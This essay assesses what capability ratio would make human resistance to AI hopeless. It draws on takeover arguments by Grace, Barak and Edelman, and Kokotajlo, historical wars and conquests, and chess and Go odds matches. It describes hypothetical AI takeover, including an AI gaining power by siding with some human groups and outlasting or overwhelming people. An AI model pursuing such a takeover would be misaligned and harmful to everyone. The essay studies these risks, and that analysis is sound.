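In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace argues that comparing an AI with an individual human is a mistake, because human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from overseas. An AI somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be expected to produce what a society produces. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, worked on it.

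If contributions simply add up, an AI that does the work of ten people would contribute 0.01% as much as the project's workforce, and it would take 10,000 copies to match that workforce. The argument therefore applies to one AI or a few, and Grace accepts that a set of AI systems could together be more capable than a large number of people. She also expects AI to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, which might make it stronger than the comparison of individuals suggests.

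Limited access to society is a separate obstacle for AI systems. People gain power through jobs, wages, legal rights and positions of trust, which they may withhold from AI. If an AI's owners keep what it earns, its work may not make it more powerful. But these limits last only as long as people can enforce them.

Grace also points out that AI tools make humans more capable. An AI agent that produced art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage where speed matters, as in rapidly changing strategic situations, but a smaller one in large, slow projects, where the time spent consulting a tool matters little.

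How far an AI could pull ahead also depends on what Grace calls headroom, meaning how much better than humans it is possible to perform. Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can already play perfectly, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. In direct competition, however, even a small improvement can change who wins. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the fields that matter, but considers the question open.

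In a reply to *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, the EA Forum version of Grace's essay, one reader expects developers to set AI systems to work on improving themselves because the competitive reward would be so large. The systems might then pass through the range where Grace's arguments apply before anyone noticed. This suggests that even if human power is collective, that would protect people only briefly.

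### Diminishing returns to strategy

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that greater intelligence gives less advantage the further ahead one plans. Small disturbances add up, as they do in weather forecasting, so beyond some point a sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule. They conclude that AI should be much better than people at engineering, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own, but only slightly better at running a company or a country.

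They also define the opponents differently, giving humans the help of AI systems with short-term goals, such as writing software or securing a network. A takeover therefore requires AI systems with long-term goals to be far more useful than those with short-term goals in several key fields. Otherwise people could get nearly the same help from systems that have no plans of their own.

Barak and Edelman use data from the Swedish army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, lower than doctors at about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But the scores show who gets these jobs, not whether cleverer executives perform better.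 They also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside it.

One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such strategies. Another denied that scientists pursue only short-term goals, noting that the mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed it. Barak and Edelman themselves mention a precedent in a footnote that counts against their argument. Teams of a human and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone, but major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once programs became so strong that the human had nothing to add.

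If returns to intelligence diminish, the stronger side's effective advantage levels off. Suppose no amount of intelligence could make a strategist more than 1.5 times as effective as the best human team. With equal resources, and with m (how decisive the contest is) equal to 2, people's chance of winning would never fall below 31%, so there would be no threshold. If m were 10, their chance would level off at about 2%. Diminishing returns therefore protect the weaker side only if the contest is not too decisive, and a long conflict made up of many independent rounds can be very decisive.

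### What a prediction would require

All five models lack two things they would need to predict a critical ratio. The first is a capability scale that has a true zero, covers both people and AI, and is measured by something other than who wins. The second is a contest function whose decisiveness is estimated from real conflicts.

It would then have to specify who is fighting, what resources they have and what counts as winning. The table shows how many times as capable as people the AI would have to be for their chance of winning to fall to 1%, the point at which the table assumes resistance is hopeless. It also assumes that people act together and that capability multiplies resources.

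| AI's resources, as a share of people's | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | 995 | 463 |
| 10% | 990 | 99 | 46 |
| 100% | 99 | 10 | 4.6 |

The largest figure is about 2,000 times the smallest, although every entry uses the same formula and definition of "hopeless". The figures would also change if people failed to unite or needed only to survive. If the difference form applied, as in the model of the race between countries, no fixed ratio would be correct.

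## What wars and conquests show

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counts 200 wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 2003. The weak side won 28.5% of them. Weak sides could not have won so often if most of these wars had exceeded a ratio at which resistance becomes hopeless.

### How unequal the sides were

Arreguín-Toft multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces. The product measures resources but not capability, because he treats technology as a multiplier of power, not a part of it. His article *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) defines a strong side as one whose product is at least ten times its opponent's. When choosing which wars to study, he halves the strong side's product, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and requires the result to be at least five times the weak side's. The two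 rules are equivalent, and his book of the same title uses the same threshold.

A ten-to-one advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a side with 3.2 times the population and 3.2 times the soldiers has one when the two ratios are multiplied. Population and armed forces usually rise together, so multiplying them nearly squares the scale, which alone would turn a critical ratio of about 3 into one of about 10. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. The American advantage was about 10 to 1 on each count. With allies included, Arreguín-Toft's measure, which halves the product, comes to 53 to 1.

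The results put a rough ceiling on how decisive such an advantage has been. Suppose the weak side's chance of winning followed the ratio form of the contest function, with the same decisiveness, m, in every war. Weak sides facing 10 to 1 or worse could then win 28.5% of the time only if m were 0.4 or less. If the advantage were measured in soldiers alone, and population were in proportion, the ceiling would be about 0.8. With m that low, the weak side's chances fall gradually as the ratio grows, with no sudden drop. But the percentages group wars at 10 to 1 with wars at 500 to 1, so they can't show how fast the weak side's chances fell within that range.

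Arreguín-Toft records stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, which favors the weak side because it can be counted as the winner before the war is over. He also leaves out the few wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal during the fighting, which may remove some cases where the weak side found a powerful ally. For many civil and colonial wars, nobody recorded how many troops each side committed or how they fought.

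### Why weak sides have won more often over time

Weak sides won about one unequal war in eight in the early 19th century and about half in the late 20th.

| Period | Wars | Weak side won | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from the 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars and stops in 1998. It reflects Arreguín-Toft's own explanation, in which a strategy is direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's forces and indirect if it aims to break the enemy's will. Guerrilla warfare is an indirect defense. Strategic bombing of civilians and the systematic killing or internment of noncombatants, which he calls barbarism, are indirect attacks. He argues that when both sides choose the same approach, the strong side wins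 quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. When they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on until the strong side tires of it.

The French Ministry of Defence's review *How the Weak Win Wars*, by Adrien Schu, reproduces the book's figures. Strong sides won 76.8% of the 151 wars in which the two sides used similar strategies, but only 36.4% of the 22 in which they used opposite ones. Weak sides won 14 of those 22, but the sample is small. If it were random, their true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Wars with opposite strategies also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7.

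But strategy cannot explain most of the upsets. Weak sides won 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach, more than twice as many as they won with opposite approaches. Strategy also cannot explain most of the trend. If the success rates had stayed constant and only the mix of strategies had changed, the weak side's share of victories would have risen by about 7 percentage points between the first period and the last, but it rose by 39. Schu points out that even in wars with similar strategies, the weak side's share of victories rose from 7% in 1800–1849 to 32% in 1950–2003.

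A narrowing gap in capability could explain part of the rise. European armies of the 19th century often had artillery, rifles and steamships that their opponents lacked, and multiplying population by soldiers leaves these out. As modern small arms spread, a 10 to 1 advantage in resources came with a smaller advantage in skill and equipment. Arreguín-Toft considers this explanation, along with the rise of nationalism and the declining number of authoritarian great powers, which may have found it easier to sustain brutal wars. The figures do not separate these causes, but they show that a critical ratio of resources estimated from the wars of 1820 would have been badly wrong by 1970.

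### How well a ratio predicts the winner

Political scientists usually compare states by a "capability ratio" that mostly measures resources. The index behind it combines each state's total and urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, and found that it did barely better than random guessing.

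Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times as well. The improvement came from how they combined the data. The standard index had predicted almost nothing, so the new score may still be unreliable. But the improvement suggests that the index predicts poorly partly because it reduces several kinds of strength to one fixed ratio. A limit of, say, five to one on that index would be a poor guide to who could still resist.

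Military spending seems to have a similarly weak effect on who wins. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) combines records of conflicts since 1948 with the military budgets of 161 countries. A 12% increase in spending goes with a 0.52% higher probability of winning. In an evenly balanced contest, the ratio form would give that result with m at about 0.1 if the 0.52% is a relative increase, or about 0.2 if it means percentage points. Spending has a clearer effect on deaths. The same increase goes with 3.4% fewer deaths on the spender's own side and 1.8% more battle deaths overall.

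These estimates probably understate how much military spending helps a government win. Governments that face dangerous enemies spend more, but they also lose more often than governments that face weak ones, which hides some of the benefit. Only about 30% of the conflicts have a clear victor. Most of the conflicts are between a government and rebels, where the army's budget may matter less than whether it can find its opponents.

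### Evidence from single battles

Battles suit the contest functions better than wars do, because both sides have usually committed their forces and one of them normally holds the field at the end. The main collection, from an organization founded by the retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy, covers battles since 1600. According to Jia and Skaperdas, Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt found that the average attacker in this collection had 2.2 times the defender's strength, and that raising the ratio to 3.2 increased the attacker's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points. If that chance was initially near 50%, this corresponds to an m of about 0.5.

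Other advantages went with much larger effects.

| Attacker's advantage | Increase in chance of winning, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One more unit of force ratio (2.2 to 3.2) | 5 |
| Surprise | 14 |
| Logistics | 20 |
| Intelligence | 26 |
| Morale | 27 |
| Leadership | 45 |

Leadership, intelligence and logistics are largely parts of capability, so skill appears to have mattered more than numbers. Technology and training had no clear effect. But the historians who rated each army's leadership and morale already knew who had won, so they may have rated the winners too highly. Jia and Skaperdas cite a check by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who reasoned that severe hindsight bias would have tied every rating closely to the results, but found few significant relationships.

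The recorded force ratio is also partly a result of the battle, because a commander may hold back his reserves when he is winning comfortably or withdraw them when he has lost hope. Jia and Skaperdas expect this to distort the data more for small engagements than for large ones.

Hwang's *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (2009) compared the ratio form with the difference form, in which doubling both armies hurts the smaller one's chances, using data from battles in 17th-century Europe and the Second World War. According to Jia and Skaperdas, Hwang concluded that the ratio form fits the 17th-century battles. This gives some support to thinking in ratios. But the result may not carry over to wars with refuges and poor information, because armies facing each other across a field came close to the idealized conditions in which Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to hold.

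Soldiers have long used the 3 to 1 rule, which holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If it were a law, it would be the best-known critical ratio in warfare. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarizes a 2004 book in which the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that nobody had found empirical support for the rule. Rotte and Schmidt's model assumes a smooth curve, so it could not have revealed a step at 3 to 1. But the average attacker in the battle data had well under three times the defender's strength, so commanders have not treated the rule as a condition for attacking.

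Biddle reached the same conclusion about Lanchester's theory, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. The theory's best-known apparent success is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, where about 73,000 Americans landed against about 21,500 Japanese. Engel reproduced the course of American losses by assuming that each dug-in defender put enemies out of action at about five times the rate of each attacker. Under the square law, the defenders would have needed to be more than 11 times as effective to make up for the difference in numbers. But Engel had daily figures for only one side and chose both rates to fit the battle, so this is a weak test. In 1962, Daniel Willard tested the square law on about 1,500 land battles and did not find the pattern of losses it predicts.

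Biddle thought that how armies use their forces matters most, and that it can sometimes make superior numbers almost irrelevant. Dupuy concluded from 81 engagements in 1943 and 1944 that German troops consistently fought more effectively than the Allied troops they faced. Germany still lost the war. Its modest lead in capability did not make up for its opponents having far more people, factories and fuel.

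### The wars that nobody fought

A side that is certain to lose has good reason to surrender without fighting, and lists of wars omit such surrenders. Records of war therefore overstate how well the average weak party would have done by resisting.

Suppose 100 weak states each face a demand from a state ten times as powerful. Ninety know they have a 1% chance of winning, so they yield. The other ten have a 41% chance because they have mountains, a reliable ally or an enemy with troubles at home, so they fight. A historian who counts only wars will find that weak states win 41% of the time at 10 to 1. If all 100 had fought, they would have won 5% of the time.

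In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All three agreed, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer with almost no armed resistance. Finland refused similar demands and fought, although the Soviet Union had more than 40 times its population. In three and a half months of war, about 25,000 Finns died and about 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing. Finland had to give up about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence. Lists of wars leave out the three countries that submitted and show Finland as the loser, even though resistance probably saved the Finnish state.

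Lists of wars also often omit the most hopeless resistance, because it ends too quickly to count as a war. Arreguín-Toft includes only conflicts with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Denmark's resistance to the German invasion of April 1940 would not qualify, since it lasted a few hours and killed a few dozen people.

Strong states also choose their wars. One that expects a long and expensive occupation may leave a weak neighbour alone, which removes from the record wars that the weak side would have won. Nobody knows how far this selection and the weak side's caution cancel out. At very large ratios the weak side's caution probably has the greater effect, because a weak state that wrongly decides to fight may lose everything, while a strong state that makes the same mistake loses much less.

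Carroll and Kenkel's better measure of power gives some evidence that wars are not a random sample of disputes. They used it to repeat a 2008 study and found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits less from the existing arrangement is much stronger than the other. Such a state can demand a great deal. Where power and benefits already match, one side may be just as dominant, but there is less to fight about, so the records contain fewer tests of what resistance could achieve.

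### Winning by outlasting the stronger side

The weaker side in an unequal war seldom destroys its opponent's army, but it can win without doing so. The United States lost about 58,000 people in Vietnam. Vietnam's government later estimated its own side's military deaths from 1954 to 1975 at about 1.1 million, roughly 19 times as many. That side still got what it was fighting for, because the United States withdrew.

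Andrew Mack gave the standard explanation of why strong states lose wars to weaker ones in 1975. The strong side's survival is not at stake, so its public or its elites eventually refuse to accept further losses. The weak side is fighting for its existence and can bear far greater losses. In Mack's account, this difference in resolve results from the difference in power, so a larger capability ratio would partly undermine the strong side's advantage.

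Arreguín-Toft doubts that resolve depends so closely on power. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders persuaded themselves that the fate of the empire depended on two small Boer republics, because the route to India passed the Cape. American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam. A strong state that believes its survival is at stake may fight accordingly, even if it is mistaken. Mack's explanation also does not make clear why weak sides did so much better after 1950 than before 1850, when the stakes were just as unequal.

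But Arreguín-Toft's own cases lend Mack some support. According to Schu, Arreguín-Toft concedes that the Vietnamese communists were losing the military contest by 1969 and won by delaying defeat until the Americans gave up. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces turned to attacks on civilians, which, according to his theory, should succeed against guerrillas. The attacks seriously hurt the resistance, but the Soviets still withdrew without winning. In both wars, the strong side's willingness to continue seems to have mattered more than the match between strategies.

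Outlasting an opponent works only if the opponent would rather stop fighting. Guerrillas fighting elsewhere cannot guard their families, farms and towns, so they leave them in enemy hands and rely on the enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft notes that the losses become prohibitive when an occupier shows no restraint or aims to destroy the weaker people. After the British took the first Boer capital in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. Trust in British civility decided the question, and they continued as guerrillas. The British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the number of combatants killed on both sides combined.

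Russia's war against the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus shows how a stronger power can destroy a weaker one's refuge. From 1830 the mountain fighters ambushed Russian columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. They held out for almost three decades, but Russia did not give up. The Russians eventually felled the forests, brought up heavy artillery and reduced the mountain strongholds to rubble by 1859.

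The United States also had the means to go further in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, concluded in 1967 that reaching North Vietnam's breaking point would have meant virtual genocide. Vietnam's victory is therefore weak evidence about the chances of a weaker side at the same capability ratio whose opponent would accept genocide or wants it. An AI that needed the resources people live on, and had no public to grow tired of the war, would be such an opponent. People could still try to defeat it or inflict more damage than it would accept, but they could not count on it losing interest.

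### Mexico and Peru

Conquests in which one side had better technology or organization are closer to a contest of capability. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and in 1521 he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca with 168 men, while an Inca army of perhaps 80,000 camped nearby. The Spaniards killed several thousand of the emperor's attendants, most of them unarmed, without losing a man.

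In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. The conquerors began with a tiny share of the resources in the regions they attacked. Their weapons were better, but not unimaginably so. They also had experience their opponents lacked. Spaniards had already conquered Caribbean islands and Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, while the Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with a moderate lead in technology, cunning and experience, long before it controlled most of the world's wealth.

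Historians such as Matthew Restall and Ross Hassig give much more weight to local allies and disease. At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and between 50,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, mainly from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Spaniards made up less than 2% of the besieging force. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother.

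A defeat during the Mexican campaign suggests that Spanish weapons were not enough to win without more help from allies and disease. In June 1520, before the epidemic struck, the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, although he had more than 1,000 Spaniards and a few thousand Tlaxcalans with him. Several hundred Spaniards died during the escape. The Incas improved with practice. In their uprising of 1536, they trapped and destroyed several Spanish relief columns in mountain passes, where horses were of little use. They failed to retake Cuzco, which fewer than 200 Spaniards held with local allies, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

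Kokotajlo can reply that recruiting allies is itself a dangerous capability. Tlaxcala supplied most of the fighters, yet Spain ended up ruling Mexico. An AI might likewise gain power by helping some groups of people against others. The point about disease does not apply to his third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, who took several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca in 1511 with roughly 1,200 men. The people he fought had no special vulnerability to European germs. But Portugal held harbours and sea routes there and did not control the great states inland.

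The larger difficulty is that these are three famous successes. In 1528 the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. Without a count of such failures, nobody can estimate how often a small force with Spanish weapons and experience would have won. The conquests do show that 500 people can start a process that brings down an empire of millions, but the 500 did not fight alone, so their success doesn't establish a capability ratio of several thousand to one.

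### Omdurman and Adwa

Observers at two African battles of the 1890s counted both armies and their losses, at least roughly. At Omdurman in Sudan, on 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's army of about 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers fought about 52,000 followers of the Mahdist state. Kitchener had machine guns, modern artillery and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdists attacked across open ground in daylight, and in a few hours they lost about 11,000 dead and 13,000 wounded. Kitchener's army lost 48 dead and about 380 wounded.

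At Adwa, on 1 March 1896, an Italian army of about 17,700, including Eritrean troops, fought roughly 100,000 Ethiopians under the emperor Menelik II. The Italians lost about 6,000 dead, 1,500 wounded and 3,000 captured. Estimates of Ethiopian losses vary, but 5,000 dead and 8,000 wounded is a reasonable middle figure. Italy had to recognize Ethiopia's independence later that year.

Lanchester's square law has weak support, but it offers a way to compare the battles. The table shows how many times as effective as an opposing soldier each soldier on the European-led side needed to be to offset the difference in numbers, and how many times as effective the losses imply he was.

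| | Omdurman | Adwa |
|---|---|---|
| European-led side's soldiers | 25,800 | 17,700 |
| Opponent's soldiers | 52,000 | 100,000 |
| European-led side's losses | 430 | 10,500 |
| Opponent's losses | 24,000 | 13,000 |
| Effectiveness needed to match the opponent | 4 times | 32 times |
| Effectiveness implied by the losses | 87 times | 9 times |

Under the linear law, which does not square the number of soldiers, Kitchener's soldiers at Omdurman needed to be twice as effective as their opponents and were about 56 times as effective. The Italians at Adwa needed to be nearly six times as effective and were only slightly more effective than their opponents. Both laws give an enormous surplus at Omdurman and a large shortfall at Adwa. These figures were calculated from the battles' results, so they could not have been used to predict who would win.

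The Mahdist defeat at Omdurman was about as close to total as any in a large battle. Resistance was futile for the Mahdists, who fought in the open, in the sense that it was hopeless. But the battle does not show the capability ratio at which resistance becomes futile. Under the square law, the sides would have been equal if each Anglo-Egyptian soldier had been four times as effective as each Mahdist. In a battle this large, a ratio of five would have made Mahdist defeat nearly certain. The result is therefore as consistent with a chance of defeat that rises steeply just above equality as with one that jumps at a ratio of 20 or 50.

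The Mahdists had earlier defeated armies with modern weapons. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian force of about 10,000 under a British officer, William Hicks, and in 1885 they captured Khartoum. Those opponents had rifles and artillery but were poorly trained or short of food. Kitchener's army had better guns in 1898, but much of the difference came from organization, since his troops were well drilled and supplied by a railway across the desert.

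Ethiopia avoided the same fate partly because Menelik had spent years acquiring rifles and artillery from European suppliers, including Italy. Most of his soldiers carried firearms, and he could raise and feed a very large army. The Italians also made the mistake of advancing at night in separate columns with poor maps. The columns lost contact with one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time.

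After its defeat at Adwa, Italy invaded Ethiopia again in October 1935. Its force grew to almost half a million troops, and it used hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia had almost no air force, and Addis Ababa fell after seven months. Ethiopians kept fighting in the countryside, and the country regained its independence in 1941, when Britain, by then at war with Italy, sent troops to help.

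## What chess and Go show about skill against resources

In most wars the two sides differ in both skill and resources, so it is hard to tell how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Chess and Go players can vary the two separately. When players are badly matched, they can remove some of the stronger player's pieces in chess or give the weaker player extra stones in Go, which is called giving odds. The handicap at which each side scores half the points measures how many resources make up for the gap in skill. Because some programs are far stronger than any human, people can measure this across very wide gaps.

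### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, the amateur rated about 1100, removed pieces from Stockfish 14 and then played it at full strength. The table uses the values that beginners learn, in which a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

| Stockfish starts without | Nominal value | Amateur's advantage in material | Amateur's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 5 | 15% | about 2% |
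| Two bishops | 6 | 18% | about 50% |
| A queen | 9 | 30% | about 90% |

Without a handicap, the estimated chance of winning was one in 1.3 million games, so the extra queen raised it by a factor of about a million. titotal offers this in reply to Robert Miles's argument that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent.

The middle row is the least certain because titotal played only four games with two extra bishops. The true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The other rows come from ten games with an extra queen and about fifty with an extra rook. With an extra knight, titotal played only a few games and won none of them.

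The amateur's chance of winning rose steeply but continuously, from near zero to near certainty, as the advantage in material grew from 15% to 30%. In the ratio form of the contest function, m would have to be between about 60 and 85 for these advantages to offset Stockfish's lead in skill, whereas the battle records suggested an m of about 0.5 for numbers of troops. titotal accordingly warns that people fighting an AI would need far more than a 30% advantage in numbers.

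### Why similar handicaps gave such different results

A rook is nominally worth one point less than two bishops, but the amateur's results with an extra rook differed greatly from those with two extra bishops. titotal attributes this to the rook's starting position in the corner, where it does little until other pieces have left the board. In the opening, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook could be used, Stockfish had usually won back most of the amateur's material advantage.

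Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run a set of chess programs built for odds games, considers the beginners' values endgame values that don't apply to the starting position. For the starting position, he values a knight at about 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, in units of one particular pawn. Two bishops are then worth about 7, nearly twice as much as a rook. Much of the apparent jump between the two handicaps therefore comes from using the beginners' values.

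A relative material advantage also grows as players exchange pieces. With an extra queen, the amateur starts with 39 points against 30. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, 27 points remain against 18, and the advantage rises from 30% to 50%. Exchanges also leave Stockfish with fewer ways to set up a complicated attack. titotal won by avoiding risks and exchanging pieces at every opportunity.

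The same handicap is worth less to a weaker player. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of how large a rating gap an extra knight can offset.

| Player who receives the extra knight | Rating gap it makes up for |
|---|---|
| International Master (about 2400) | 1,000 points |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | 50 |

Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that one extra knight seldom settles the game. As a child, titotal regularly lost to a father playing without his queen. In the contest models, luck varies more in games between beginners, which makes the contest less decisive. The value of an advantage in resources therefore depends on how well its owner can use it, and people who didn't know how to use their advantage over an AI would get less from it than the amateur got from the queen.

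### Programs that play for mistakes

Readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It looks for the best moves against perfect replies, but a side missing its queen loses against perfect replies whatever it does. A strong human in that position would avoid exchanges, complicate the game and wait for a mistake. titotal had also suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish here, by setting traps an amateur would fall for.

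Later results with Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, support the objection. Its developers made versions for odds games. These play as if the opponent is good enough to score half the points with the handicap, but not perfect. They also avoid even exchanges because, as Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

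By late 2025, a human needed to be close to International Master strength, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz (fast chess) against a version of Leela playing without its queen. A player called titotal, rated about 1,300 points below that level, had won 90% of games against Stockfish playing without its queen. Blitz favours the program, perhaps by 600 points, but that still leaves a gap of at least 700 points between the human skill needed against each program. Both programs are far stronger than any human at ordinary chess. How much missing material a program's skill can make up for therefore depends on what the program was built to do, and can't be inferred from its rating in ordinary games.

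The most careful test took place on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on one graphics card. It won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

The players' average rating was 2166, so by the Elo formula Leela performed like a player rated 2321 who had all the pieces. Many of the players were between 12 and 23 years old and probably stronger than their ratings. Winning required great precision. Chess sites score each player's accuracy by how good a program judges the moves to be, and nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%. Some players lost with scores as high as 92%.

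Against opponents rated 2150 or more, Leela's performance rose to 2417. When it is far behind early on, it often allows a draw by repeating moves. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight. Only two games in Jerusalem used a knight handicap, and Leela won both, so the 2600 figure depends mainly on other games.

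Much stronger players have struggled when they had less time.

| Leela starts without | Human side | Pace | Humans' share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Players averaging 2166 | slow | 29% |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | blitz | 25% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 32% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 13% |

The second row covers 59 games, of which Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook and by 14 to 2 with an extra knight. With an extra queen, he drew a match at bullet, which is even faster than blitz. According to Kaufman, Nakamura had expected the rook to make more of a difference. By the Elo formula, the rook was worth about 200 points more to him than the knight, the same as the difference between Kaufman's two estimates for slow chess. Leela had better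 hardware in the rook match, so the true difference may be slightly larger.

In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played hundreds of games before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won 20 to 14. The runner-up lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to an even score.

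Players used to regard a handicap of this size as grounds for resigning. The exchange rate has moved several hundred points in the program's favour within a few years, and much of the recent progress has come from better search rather than better networks. A limit based on how many pieces Stockfish could give away in 2023 would already be out of date. But people can also learn: Xiong lost more than he won on his first day, and said that earlier practice against Leela playing without its queen had helped him.

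### Time as a resource

Thinking time is a resource in chess, as pieces are. Kaufman estimates its value by comparing Leela's rook-odds results in blitz and slow chess. Leela's performance rating was 2909 against the grandmasters in blitz and 2321 against the Jerusalem players in slow chess. The slower pace therefore helped the humans by about 600 rating points, slightly more than the roughly 500 that Kaufman gives as the usual estimate for ordinary chess.

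In a 60-move game, each player has about five minutes at the blitz pace and two hours at the slow one. Having 24 times as long to think improved the humans' odds about 32-fold. In the ratio form, m is therefore about 1.1 for thinking time, or about 130 points for each doubling. This roughly matches Kaufman's estimate that players lose about 100 points when their main time falls from 90 minutes to 45. But with so few games, luck alone could have changed the 600-point figure by about 140 points in either direction.

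A little extra time can matter a great deal at the end of a long game. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, most of them with three minutes per player and no extra time. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and Leela's performance fell by more than 100 points. Wins against the program took more than 70 moves on average, so the change gave a winning player over a minute more. Some of the players' improvement may have come from practice, because many had already played the program without the extra second.

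Speed helps less in chess than it could in a real conflict, because a program that finds its move in a second still has to wait for its opponent to reply. One reader of titotal's experiment expected an AI to be so much faster that people would seem as slow as plants to it. If it could act again while they were still deciding, its speed would give it extra moves as well as better ones. People who can make an AI wait, for example by requiring approval before it acts, keep some of the benefit that the Jerusalem players had.

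### Handicaps in Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and win by surrounding more territory than the opponent. The weaker player can start with extra stones. This handicap can be adjusted in finer steps than removing chess pieces allows, and it takes nothing away from the stronger player, so Go gives a better scale for measuring skill against resources.

The clearest evidence of how large a head start now offsets a Go program's greater skill comes from a three-game match in Seoul in July 2026 between Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, and KataGo, the strongest openly available program. Shin started each game with two stones, worth about 18 points of territory. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won 2 to 1. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, and many experts would have counted a single win as a success.

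In the first game, KataGo's greater skill overcame the handicap. Broadcasters' estimates had put Shin's chance of winning above 99%, but he made a serious mistake in one corner and eventually resigned. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

His approach in the second game resembled the amateur's against Stockfish. He chose a known opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled about a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He had planned to avoid fights, but in the middle of the game he cut one of KataGo's large groups in two. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* quotes him as saying that he would not have done it if he had been short of time.

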